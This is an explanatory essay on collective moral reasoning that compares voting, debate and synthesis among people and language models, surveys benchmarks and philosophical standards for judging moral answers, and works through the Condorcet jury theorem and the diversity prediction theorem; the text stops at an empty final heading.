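# Do several partial perspectives reason better than one on moral questions?

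## The claim that several partial perspectives reason better than one

Collective moral reasoning means settling what someone ought to do by combining the judgments of several reasoners, each a person or a language model that gives an answer and reasons for it. Juries, parliaments and hospital ethics committees work this way, and in the last few years computer scientists have used groups of language models in the same way. One common defence of the practice is that any single reasoner has only a partial perspective, meaning that the facts, principles or methods they use leave out something relevant to the question. The argument is that if reasoners leave out different things, they can reach conclusions together that none of them would reach alone.

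The claim is attractive but rather vague. Reasoning together can mean procedures as different as counting votes and debating at length, and "better" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the group must outperform.

### Aristotle and Mill

The best-known early statement of this claim is in Aristotle's *Politics*, Book III, chapter 11. Aristotle is asking who should hold supreme power in a city and, having found fault with rule by the good and by the one best man, he considers the many. He says that ordinary people may judge better together than the few good people do, much as a feast with many contributors can surpass a dinner that one host pays for. His reason is that each person has some share of virtue and practical sense, and different people notice different things. He writes of music and poetry that "some understand one part, and some another, and among them they understand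 the whole".

Aristotle hedges this heavily. He doubts that it holds for every body of people, since it would then hold for animals too, and he would let the many deliberate and sit in judgment but not hold the high offices individually. He also considers the objection that judgment should belong to experts, because only a doctor can tell whether another doctor treated a patient well. He replies that the many, if they are not too debased, may as a body judge as well as the experts or better. He adds that in some arts the maker is not the best judge, as when the person who lives in a house knows more about it than the builder.

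The feast is an incomplete model of moral judgment, though, because nobody has to reconcile the dishes. If one citizen understands part of a case and says yes, while another understands a different part and says no, they need a procedure for reaching a verdict, and the chapter does not describe one.

Chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) comes closer. Mill defends free discussion first when the received opinion is false, and then when it is true but its believers have stopped thinking about it. In a third case, which he considers more common than either, the conflicting doctrines "share the truth between them", and the unpopular one supplies what the popular one omits. His historical example is Rousseau. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and modern science, and Mill thinks they were on the whole nearer the truth than Rousseau was, but that Rousseau's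 attack on artificial society contained exactly the truths they lacked. Mill makes the same argument about ethics. He thinks that the morality of the Christian churches is incomplete, and that modern Europeans get whatever sense of public duty they have from Greek and Roman sources.

Mill argues that very few people are broad-minded and impartial enough to combine opposing partial views, so this has to happen through a rough struggle between partisans. The partisans themselves often become more sectarian, and the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who hears both sides. Mill adds that when two opinions compete on a great practical question, the one that happens to be in the minority most deserves encouragement, because it represents the interests that everybody else is neglecting.

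Aristotle's and Mill's arguments support different procedures. Aristotle's assembly could plausibly decide by vote. A vote would not suit Mill's purposes, because educated Europeans voting in 1760 would have rejected Rousseau's contribution along with his errors. Mill's argument points towards a synthesis, a single answer that draws on several and may differ from all of them, and it suggests that someone outside the dispute should produce it. Neither man offers evidence beyond examples, and both assume that the partial views will fit together. They may not, because two people who each see part of a case can each be wrong about the part they see.

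### What reasoners can differ in

Suppose a man asks a hospital not to tell his elderly mother that she has cancer, and an ethics committee must advise her doctors. The members may know different facts. A nurse has heard the mother ask twice about her test results, while a social worker knows that an earlier diagnosis led to a severe depression. The members may also apply different principles. Even if they share every fact and principle, they may search for an answer in different ways. One member looks for precedents, another reasons down from a general rule, and a third imagines the case from the mother's point of view and then from the son's.

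Four families of principle come up repeatedly in this field. A utilitarian asks which act will produce the most well-being. A deontologist asks whether the act conforms to a duty or rule, such as the rule against lying, whose force does not depend on the outcome. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest and kind person would do. Care ethics starts from the needs of particular people who depend on one another, here the mother and her son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces this approach mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s.

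Different moral theories can give the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) introduces utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics with a case on which they agree, helping someone in need. A utilitarian would help because it maximises well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because it is benevolent. A committee with a member from each camp would agree on what to do in this case, but for different reasons.

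Whether a group's differences help it reason depends on what kind they are. A nurse and a social worker may each contribute a true fact to the case file. A utilitarian and a deontologist may still disagree after reading the whole file, and more facts might not settle the disagreement. Variety in how people search for answers also helps because it makes correlated errors less likely, meaning mistakes that reasoners tend to make on the same questions and in the same direction.

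### Language models as members of a group

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. It answers a question piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and usually drawing one at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run. A researcher can therefore make a group out of a single model by asking it the question many times. The researcher can also give each copy of the model a role in its written instructions ("answer as a utilitarian would") or bring in different models.

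Assigned roles warrant some skepticism because, as Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, giving copies of the same model different roles does not give them the different knowledge that different training would. In the hospital case, instructions can change which principles a copy applies, and perhaps how it searches, but the copy playing the nurse knows nothing about the patient that the other copies don't.

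Researchers then choose whether the members may see one another's answers. In an ensemble, the members answer separately, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers. In a debate, the members read one another's answers and may revise their own. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that debate among language models uses a lot of computation and that the models can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure.

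*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports an experiment with a design typical of tests on moral questions. Six language models rated how acceptable an act was in a series of dilemmas, both alone and in groups of two or three. Each group discussed each dilemma over six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment, and then each member gave a final rating in private. This kind of design can show that discussion changes the ratings, but it cannot by itself show that discussion improves them, because moral dilemmas have no set of known correct answers to compare the ratings with.

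### What the group has to beat

Even when questions have known answers, researchers can easily make a group look better than it is. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) describe a hypothetical case in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups pull more than the average individual, but that isn't evidence of good teamwork, because each group has four people pulling. The equivalent for questions is to compare a group's answer with a single-pass baseline, meaning one reasoner's single attempt.

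Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck prefer to compare a group with what its members would have achieved separately. In brainstorming studies, experimenters do this with "nominal groups", whose members list ideas in separate rooms. The experimenters then merge the lists and remove duplicates. Groups that talked hardly ever produced as many ideas as the nominal groups, and their ideas were no better on average.

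For groups that answer questions, "the group does better" can mean any of four things:

- The group beats its average member. Psychologists call this weak synergy.
- The group beats its best member. This is strong synergy, and some researchers count a tie.
- The group beats a matched baseline, that is, independent answers from the same reasoners, combined by vote, at a cost comparable to the group's. Any improvement that remains after this comparison is a coordination gain.
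- The group reaches a sound conclusion that no member held.

A group can score higher than its average member and still score lower than its best one. In an invented example, three members answer a long list of yes-or-no questions alone and score 60, 65 and 80 per cent. They then debate each question, and the group scores 75 per cent. That is about seven points above the members' average of about 68, but five points below the best member's score.

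If the members' errors are independent, a majority vote would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. The majority is right when all three members are right (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.312) or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways (0.078, 0.168 and 0.208), and these probabilities sum to 0.766. A researcher could truthfully report that debate raised accuracy from 68 to 75 per cent, even though a vote without debate would have scored higher.

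The vote also used only three answers per question, while a debate with two rounds of revision uses nine. A strictly matched baseline would take the vote over nine answers too. This is easy to do with language models but nearly impossible with people, who remember their earlier answers.

We can't tell from these scores whether the group reached a conclusion that no member held. All three members are wrong on 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 2.8 per cent of the questions, and the group could have scored 75 whether it got all of those right or none, so someone has to check the answers question by question. At least one member is right on the other 97 per cent, so a judge who could always pick the right member would score 97. This makes choosing among answers look very powerful, and also makes it easy to cheat by using the answer key to choose.

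The same caution applies to comparisons with the best member. The member who scored 80 per cent can be identified only after someone has marked the answers, and a group that can't tell who its best member is can't simply adopt that person's answers. Doing worse than the best member may therefore be excusable, but doing worse than the vote is harder to excuse, because voting doesn't require knowing who is good.

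Human groups often fail the easier tests. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) had 146 students rank twelve objects by their usefulness after a plane crash in northern Canada, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. Measured against an expert ranking, the groups scored 0.2 points below their average member, a negligible difference given how widely the groups varied, and 5.5 points below their best member. Some of the gap between the groups and their best members is probably luck, since the highest of three scores on a single exercise tends to be partly due to chance.

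Studies with language models do not all produce the same ranking. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used five copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of questions. Pappu and colleagues put four different models into open discussion on five sets, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

| Per cent correct | Best member | Vote without discussion | Group after discussion |
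|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80 | 77 | 75 |
| Choi and colleagues, average of seven sets | none (copies of one model) | 77 | 74 |
| Pappu and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 78 | 73 | 76 |
| Pappu and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 14 | 28 |

A single Qwen model averaged 72, so debate did help there, but less than voting did. In the experiment with different models, discussion beat voting on all five sets but did worse than the best single model on each. Each set had 100 questions, however, and several of the margins were a handful of questions or fewer. Discussion may have beaten voting here because a vote among unequal models counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's, which is not a problem with copies of one model.

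The comparison is also uneven because discussion used several times as many responses as voting in both experiments. This strengthens the case for voting in the first experiment. In the second, it is unclear whether the models gained from the discussion itself or from the extra computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) notes that none of the earlier debate studies it discusses held computing budgets equal either.

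"Best member" is also ambiguous. Pappu and colleagues compare their teams with an ideal that gets a question right whenever at least one model does, which scores 88.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond. When they told the team which model was strongest on each question, its score rose to 83 per cent, above the best single model's 78 but below the ideal. Whether that team achieved strong synergy depends on whether "best" means best overall or best on each question. Either way, the team had a hint that ordinary groups do not get.

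### Five mechanisms

A group could do better than one reasoner in five ways. In averaging, members answer separately, and combining their answers by a vote or a mean partly cancels their errors. In selection, the group produces several answers and keeps the one judged best, so the gain depends on how good the judge is. In argument, members read one another's reasons and give up answers they can no longer defend. In pooling, members combine facts that each held separately and reach an answer that none of them could have reached from their own facts alone. In composition, someone writes a synthesis that might take a principle from one member and an exception from another. If one member would tell the mother with cancer everything and another would tell her nothing, the synthesis might be to ask her how much she wants to know, which neither had proposed.

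## How to judge whether a moral answer is better

Asking the mother how much she wants to know sounds better than telling her everything or nothing. But before a researcher can count it as a gain from reasoning together, they need a reference standard to score all three answers against. This is whatever a study uses to score moral answers, such as majority opinion or an expert's checklist, much as a teacher uses an answer key to mark sums.

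The choice of standard can determine the result in advance. A procedure that matches public opinion well may be bad at noticing whom an answer would hurt, so it could win under one standard and lose under another. No standard is free of moral judgment. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgment. We still have to decide whose judgment to use and under what conditions they should make it.

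### What improvement could mean

Philosophers disagree about what a moral judgment is, and therefore about what makes one better than another. Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the mother has a right to know her diagnosis, she has it even if her son, her doctors and the whole committee think otherwise. On this view, a group's answer is better when it is closer to those facts. Although this account is the easiest to state, it is the hardest to use in an experiment because nobody can look up the moral facts.

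Constructivists think the correct moral principles are those that a suitable procedure, such as agreement under fair conditions, would produce. John Rawls's political philosophy is the usual example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls holds that we justify a conception of justice by showing that it is the best suited to settle competing claims on scarce resources, which it cannot do unless people widely accept its principles. For a constructivist, the committee's answer improves as it gets closer to what the ideal procedure would produce. A real committee only approximates that procedure, and would do so poorly if it never consulted the mother.

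An expressivist thinks that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. Someone who says "it is wrong to keep this from her" is expressing disapproval of doing so, or a commitment against it. An expressivist can still call one moral answer better than another, because one attitude can rest on better information or fit better with the person's other attitudes. But she will add that calling it better expresses a further attitude. So she cannot judge the committee's change of mind independently of her own attitudes, though she can say whether she endorses it and why.

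Rawls thought that ethics could make progress without settling this dispute. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he says that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist or whether emotions cause moral judgments.

### Reflective equilibrium

The method Rawls proposed in 1951 starts with people he calls competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, be willing to reconsider when they hear new reasons, and be able to imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. He does not define them by the principles they accept, because he wants to use their judgments to test principles, and defining them that way would make the test circular.

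Rawls also counts only some of the judgments that competent judges make. The judge must have nothing to gain from the decision, feel certain of it, and have looked carefully into the facts after everyone concerned had a fair chance to state their side. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest cannot say, Rawls discards all of those judgments.

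The next step is to look for principles that would yield the surviving judgments, and then test the principles. Competent judges should still accept them after open discussion, and the principles should help with cases that people find difficult. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, people sometimes decide on reflection that the judgment was wrong.

Rawls later developed this two-way process into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. Suppose a committee member believes that doctors must never mislead patients, but also sees nothing wrong with a surgeon sounding more confident than the evidence warrants to calm a frightened patient. She has to qualify the principle or withdraw the judgment. She reaches a narrow equilibrium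 if she only makes her existing opinions consistent. A wide equilibrium requires her to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics.

Nobody can complete a wide equilibrium, since there are always more arguments to consider. This gives some support to reasoning in groups, because other people can supply principles and objections that one person would not think of. But Rawls describes the method as one for an individual working out her own views. Some philosophers have proposed public versions that draw on surveys or interviews, and they disagree about whether to take theories from the public or only judgments about cases.

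Reflective equilibrium is also hard to use as a reference standard. Richard Brandt objected that people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs is no evidence that the beliefs are credible, so the method could produce a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has tested her views against every argument she can find is at least better placed than someone who has not. A second objection is that two careful people may reach conflicting equilibria. T. M. Scanlon advises tracing where their reasoning diverged and asking whether either of them made a mistake there. If neither did, he is prepared to call both views equally justified. A researcher could compare a group's answer with an individual's in this way, but might find that neither is better justified.

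### Agreement with a human majority

Experimenters need a quicker standard, and the easiest one to use is what most people say. Much of the data comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. The Scruples collection draws on this forum, as do several later ones. Researchers have usually reduced the replies to a single label, taken from the majority or from the most popular comment.

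Agreement with that label measures how well a reasoner predicts this community's verdict. Its members are people comfortable airing personal disputes online, and about 63 per cent of their verdicts clear the poster, so a model that cleared everybody would do fairly well. Readers also hear only the poster's account, which fails Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned should have a chance to state their side. A single label also treats a 55 to 45 split among readers the same as a 95 to 5 split.

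In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) preserved the split in people's judgments. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the forum with 51,776 human judgments and asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from each model. If 55 per cent of people accepted an act and a model accepted it in 85 per cent of its runs, the gap would be 30 points.

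The models' verdicts were close to people's when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A mixed panel of all ten models had the smallest average gap, 22 points, only slightly below the 23 points of the best single model, OpenAI's o1. The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of the values that models mentioned, whereas the ten values people mentioned most made up 35.2 per cent of human mentions.

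The comparison is flawed because people judged the original posts, while the tested models judged retellings. Russo and colleagues had a model retell each dilemma in neutral language so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise posts from their training data, and some of the gap may come from this retelling. A close match also wouldn't necessarily show that a model judges well, because people might split evenly only because half of them have misread the situation, and the model would then be repeating their mistake.

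### Agreement on the reasons

Two reasoners can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the verdict alone will not show the difference. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 short items from ETHICS, an established collection of moral test questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the items.

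Their reasons matched much less well. In the commonsense and deontology items, people and models could choose one or more of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both parties chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one picks harm and respect while the other picks harm and justice, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33. For the other two fields, which allowed only one choice, they measured how often two parties chose the same option.

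| Overlap or agreement on reasons | Among people | Among the three commercial models | Among four open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense items: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology items: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Deontology items: status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice items: type of reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

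Agreement between people and models was lowest on principles in deontology, at 0.235, but people hardly agreed with one another on these either, at 0.265. The stronger result is that the three commercial models agreed with one another more than with people on every row. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, did so only on the two rows about principles.

In one deontology item, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth offers the excuse that they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but their reasons differed. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong, apparently reacting to the theft rather than to the question.

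The five people had broadly Central European backgrounds, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Even so, the figures matter for assembling a group, because three models from three companies may draw on a narrower range of moral grounds than three people from the same part of Europe.

### Expert rubrics

Another approach is to mark the reasoning rather than the verdict. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64 per cent of them with doctorates, wrote marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each scenario has between 20 and 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed every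 list.

About 39 per cent of the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations. Another 24 per cent concern whether it explains how those considerations relate to one another, and the rest cover clarity, helpfulness and the avoidance of harmful or illegal advice. Each criterion has a weight from plus three (critically important) to minus three (critically detrimental). Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and reasoning that does the reverse should score 0.

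The main results cover half of the scenarios and fourteen models from 2025. They score each model's "thinking trace", the working it produces before its reply, or a summary of that working where the company does not release it. One of the fourteen, GPT-oss-120b, also acts as the judge that decides whether each trace meets each criterion, so it marks its own work along with everyone else's. On average the traces satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48 per cent of those on integrating considerations. (These averages come from the table of results. The accompanying text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, which the table does not support.)

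A smaller set of 150 scenarios tests whether models can reason within a given moral theory, using criteria that experts wrote from that theory's standpoint. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian deontology and 64.8 per cent on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. They did worse on Aristotelian virtue ethics, averaging 58.0 per cent, and on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept, averaging 56.7 per cent. Scores on Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, ranged from 41 to 72 per cent. Individual models varied most on virtue ethics, from 28 to 75 per cent.

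The criteria differ between theories, so stricter marking of virtue ethics could produce the same pattern. If the difference is real, it complicates experiments that give copies of one model different theories to represent. The utilitarian copy might prevail simply because the model is better at playing a utilitarian than a virtue ethicist.

A rubric could also favour one verdict without anyone intending it. To check for this, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, although a test on 30 cases would detect only a fairly large bias. Both averages were far below full marks, even though experts had written the reasoning to be good. A rubric lists everything its writer and reviewer would want mentioned,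 and a sensible person may settle the case without mentioning many of these points.

Length is a worse problem when comparing groups with individuals. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and in several model families a smaller model outscored the largest one, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps. *MOREBENCH* therefore has a second version that scales scores down as average length increases. Three reasoners who merge their lists of considerations will meet more criteria than any one of them did, even if none of them has weighed the considerations against each other. A fair test would have to let the single reasoner write as much as the group.

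### Consistency and stability

A researcher can test consistency without deciding which verdict is right, by checking whether a reasoner treats like cases alike. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models this way on 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. When they changed a trivial detail, or added or removed a minor sentence, 7.5 per cent of verdicts changed, about as many as the models' own randomness would produce. When they retold the same conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, 24.3 per cent changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 per cent changed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when only the instructions varied.

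People have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

Almost anyone would call this kind of inconsistency a fault, but consistency is only weak evidence that a reasoner's answers are good. A reasoner who blames the narrator every time is consistent, and averaging a group's answers can make the group look consistent when its members are not. Some changes of verdict are also reasonable. If the narrator adds that he has reacted this way before, that may be new evidence about him.

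Stability after criticism is closer to what Rawls had in mind. An answer that survives a good objection has passed a test that an unchallenged answer has not. But a reasoner may also keep an answer out of stubbornness, or give it up out of timidity when the objection is bad. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line reporting that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, the share of verdicts blaming him alone rose by 4.3 percentage points. The models may have treated other people's opinions as evidence or merely followed the crowd, and the change in verdict doesn't show which. Someone also has to judge whether an objection was good, and judges tend to favour answers that fit their own outlook.

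Instability may also reflect the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the reasoner. In dilemmas where reasoning models re-checked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the instructions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent where they never re-checked. This is probably because difficult dilemmas cause both the re-checking and the disagreement, not because re-checking makes the reasoning worse.

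### When the majority is the standard

Majority opinion is a biased standard for judging groups because it favours them over individuals. Suppose 60 per cent of a population think an act is wrong, and a study counts the majority view as correct. A person drawn at random will match the standard 60 per cent of the time. If several people drawn this way vote independently, the group's majority will match it more often.

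| People voting | Vote matches the majority view (%) | Vote is right if the minority is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 |
| 9 | 73 | 27 |

When a study defines the correct answer as the one that 60 per cent of people give, larger groups score higher because their majority vote is more likely to match that answer. Their members need not have learned anything or reasoned any better. If the other 40 per cent are right, larger groups choose the wrong answer more often and still score higher.

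Language models are not random draws from the human population, so the result isn't guaranteed for them. On questions where a panel of models leans away from human opinion, voting will tend to make the mismatch worse. But models that match the human majority on almost nine items in ten will usually lean the same way, and voting will then raise their score whether or not the majority is right. Russo and colleagues report that the average gap fell from 22 points to 8 when they prompted models with values sampled from what people had said about similar topics. This success deserves the same caution, because the prompts came from the same body of human answers that supplied the standard.

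A dissenter who is right loses marks under this standard. In one of the justice items in Machidon and colleagues' study, a seller claims that he deserves good advertising from his customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but none of the three commercial models did. The models' answer counts as an error, though plenty of people would agree with it. A synthesis can do just as badly, because it may not be one of the permitted answers. If the only choices are "tell her" and "don't tell her", a model can't answer "ask her how much she wants to know".

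One defence of relying on moral consensus is that every method must do so at some point. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil uses this argument to defend Rawls against R. M. Hare and Peter Singer's charge of subjectivism. O'Neil stresses that Rawls counts only a consensus among competent judges, which is a much more demanding standard than a count of forum replies. But this standard gives no verdict when competent judges disagree, and those are the questions on which people might most want a group's help.

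### Errors that do not depend on a theory of morality

We can identify some mistakes in moral answers whichever account of morality is true. The clearest is relying on a false belief about the facts. Rawls's example is the Inquisition, which defended persecuting heretics by claiming that their teaching caused more people to be damned. There was no acceptable evidence for this belief, and Rawls concludes that the proceedings were unjust. A realist can say that the inquisitors were wrong about what the facts required of them, and an expressivist can say that their approval of persecution rested on a belief they had no grounds for.

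A second mistake is to overlook someone the decision affects. Traditions that disagree about much else treat this as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position describes how Kant, Adam Smith and Rousseau each built an impartial point of view into their account of moral reasoning. A third mistake is inconsistency. If the committee would tell a father his diagnosis but hide the same diagnosis from a mother, and can't point to a relevant difference, it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

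These tests are neutral between theories of what morality is, but they still rely on moral assumptions. Rawls has to assume that people must have evidence for a belief before they act on it against others. People who agree that nobody should be overlooked may still disagree about whether animals or future generations count. An inconsistency between verdicts shows that something is wrong, but not which verdict to give up.

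Still, they give a researcher something to count that doesn't reward a group merely for agreeing with the public. In the hospital case, suppose the committee assumes that the mother would rather not know her results, and the nurse then reports that the mother has asked about them twice. An answer that takes this into account corrects that mistake, and a realist, a constructivist and an expressivist could all call it better. If the committee still disagrees once it has the facts right, has considered everyone and is treating like cases alike, these tests cannot show which side is correct.

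## Averaging and voting on independent moral judgments

An ensemble is the simplest way to combine partial perspectives. Averaging helps only when members make different mistakes, so that their errors offset each other. Mathematicians know a lot about when this happens, but moral questions don't fit their assumptions well.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the best-known result in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters, n. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

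P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

If five independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time, about eight points more often than a single voter. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three voters are right (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346), that four are (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259) and that all five are (0.6⁵ = 0.078). If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 31.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

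Condorcet's theorem extends this to larger groups. The majority's accuracy rises towards certainty with each extra pair of voters when p is above one half, and falls towards zero when p is below one half. With 101 voters each, the first group in the example would be right about 98 per cent of the time and the second about 2 per cent.

The voters cannot tell from the result which kind of group they are in. If a large number of independent voters split 60 to 40, p is probably close to either 0.6 or 0.4, but the split doesn't show which. Without an answer key, a group that votes on a moral question may not know whether voting has helped.

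### Whether moral judgments meet the assumptions

The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the central philosophical commitment of all such results. Moral realists can easily accept it. So can constructivists, as long as the correct answer is the one an ideal procedure would produce rather than whatever this vote produces. Expressivists have more difficulty, because they think that calling the majority correct expresses an attitude, and they have to explain what it means for a judgment to have a probability of being correct. Studies that treat majority opinion as the correct answer avoid the problem, but this makes it much easier for a vote to succeed.

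Voters must also be right more than half the time. A prejudice that most voters share can make them wrong more often than right on the questions it affects. If slaveholders had voted on whether slavery was permissible, a larger electorate would probably have made the wrong answer more likely.

Critics of the theorem's use in politics make a related argument based on disagreement between parliaments. If moral facts are the same in every country, and legislators are even slightly better than chance at finding them, then independent votes in chambers of several hundred people should nearly always come out the same way. But parliaments disagree on abortion and euthanasia. One reply is that the right law depends on local circumstances, though this explains differences in tax policy better than it explains opposite laws on euthanasia. I think the argument shows that at least one assumption fails,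 but not which one. For example, legislators who follow a party line are not voting independently, however good their individual judgment is.

Votes may not be independent even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of correlated votes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy or overheated room. For example, if a hospital ethics committee relies on a single case file that wrongly records that the mother asked not to hear her diagnosis, every member is more likely to judge wrongly. Adding members would not fix this, because they would rely on the same file.

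A theorist can try to defend the independence assumption by holding shared influences fixed. Among committees given the same misleading file, one member's error gives no further evidence about another's. But in those cases most members are probably wrong, so the competence assumption fails. Holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters do better than chance in every kind of case.

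Suppose a group votes on a series of cases. In three-quarters of them, the evidence is sound and each member is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other quarter, the evidence is misleading and each member is right 30 per cent of the time. Overall, each member is right 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), as in the earlier example.

| Voters | Majority right if errors are independent (%) | Majority right if a quarter of cases mislead everyone (%) |
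|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 68 | 67 |
| 25 | 85 | 74 |
| 101 | 98 | 75 |

With five voters the difference is hardly noticeable. A very large group gets almost all the sound cases right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it can never do better than 75 per cent. The encyclopedia entry takes a similar view of the theorem in general, concluding that it is plausible that larger groups are more reliable, but not that huge groups are infallible.

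Repeated runs of one language model on the same question, with the same wording, are independent draws, so the independence assumption holds. Voting over many runs selects the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding runs makes the vote more reliably wrong. On a moral question, voting removes some randomness but doesn't change the model's outlook.

### Averaging ratings on a scale

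People often judge blame in degrees, and a group can then take the mean of its members' ratings. An identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, relates the group's error to its members' errors:

(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

Here t is the right value, the xᵢ are the members' ratings and c is their mean. The crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared difference between their ratings and the mean. To prove this, we split each member's error into the difference between their rating and the mean and the difference between the mean and the right value. Squaring the sum of these two differences produces a cross term, which disappears when we average over the members because their differences from the mean add up to zero.

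Suppose three people rate how blameworthy the son is for asking the hospital to deceive his mother, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). They say 2, 5 and 8, and we assume that the right value is 6. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. Their mean rating is 5, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The squared error of the mean rating is 1, which equals the average squared error minus the average squared distance (7 − 6). This is much lower than the average person's squared error, but the same as that of the most accurate person, who said 5.

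This identity holds for any numbers, so it isn't evidence that crowds are wise about blame. If the right value were 9, the three ratings would be just as diverse, but the crowd's squared error would be 16, while the person who said 8 would have a squared error of 1. Greater diversity doesn't guarantee a better answer either. If the ratings were 0, 5 and 10, diversity would rise from 6 to about 16.7, but the members' average squared error would rise by the same amount, and the mean would still be 5.

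Averaging helps when members' ratings fall on both sides of the right value. If the right value is 6 and the ratings are 2, 3 and 4, the mean is off by 3, and the members are also off by 3 on average. The identity still gives a small gain for this crowd, but only because squaring gives so much weight to the error of the person who said 2.

The calculation also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Two people could agree completely about the son and still give different numbers because one of them keeps 10 for murderers.

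### How many independent voters a group is worth

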